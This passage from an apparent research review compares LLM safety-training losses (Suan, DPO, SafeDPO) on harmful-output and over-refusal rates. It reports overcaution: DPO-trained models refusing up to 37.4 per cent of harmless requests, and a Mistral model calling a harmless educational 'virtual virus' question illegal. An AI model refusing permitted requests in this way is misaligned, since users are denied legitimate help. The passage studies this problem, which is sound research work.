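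Cherednichenko and Klypa reply that some of the rival models had deteriorated so much that their safety scores mean little. A model that writes nonsense gives no usable instructions. The objection is fair for Gemma-2, where SafeDPO's quality score on AlpacaEval fell from 4.37 to 2.13. It is less convincing for Qwen-3 with DPO, which scored 4.28, close to Suan's 4.35. That model seems to have been safer because it was more cautious. It refused 34.6 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench requests, compared with 5.0 per cent for Suan.

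One of those requests asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO version of Mistral called this illegal, and the SafeDPO version advised against it. The Suan version gave general steps, including testing on an isolated machine.

The comparison probably favours Suan somewhat. Suan was tuned with Llama-3.1 on three of the benchmarks that appear in the final results, while the other methods ran with their published defaults. Those defaults may suit this training set-up poorly, since it used compressed models and small added matrices. Kim and colleagues found that DPO refused at most 4 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, but here it refused between 13.6 and 37.4 per cent of a sample of 100, depending on the model. Over-refusal under DPO therefore depends on the set-up as well as the loss.

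In the refusal experiment, the model became less cautious when displacement occurred. Here, models trained with the methods that lowered the probability of preferred responses became too cautious. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. Pushing one refusal below another can make a model less likely to refuse in general, while pushing detailed harmful answers below safe ones can make it less likely to give detailed answers of any kind. This is a conjecture, because Cherednichenko and Klypa did not trace where the lost probability went.

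### Does the loss need a harm label?

Suan's loss contains no harm label, safety margin or severity score, yet it gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than SafeDPO in these tests. This is evidence that training need not push harder on harmful responses than on other rejected ones. DPO's loss has no harm term either, and DPO cut harmful output from 41.8 to 6.1 per cent. For these models, pushing rejected responses down too hard appears to have been a bigger problem than not pushing hard enough.

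Cherednichenko and Klypa still relied on harm labels in the data, using PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels to select safe responses as preferred and unsafe ones as rejected. In these pairs, "rejected" already means "harmful", so the loss rarely treats a merely less helpful response as if it were dangerous. This fits the evidence from SafeDPO, where ordering the pairs correctly mattered more than adding the margin.

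The tests also don't measure severity, because they count C and D as one failure each. Suan lets through more harmful answers than DPO does, and whether fewer refusals justify this depends on how many of those answers resemble D.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained models on HH-RLHF, which doesn't label each response for safety. Training on it would be a much better test of whether a loss works without harm information, but they report only the models' quality scores, not how often the models produced harmful output.
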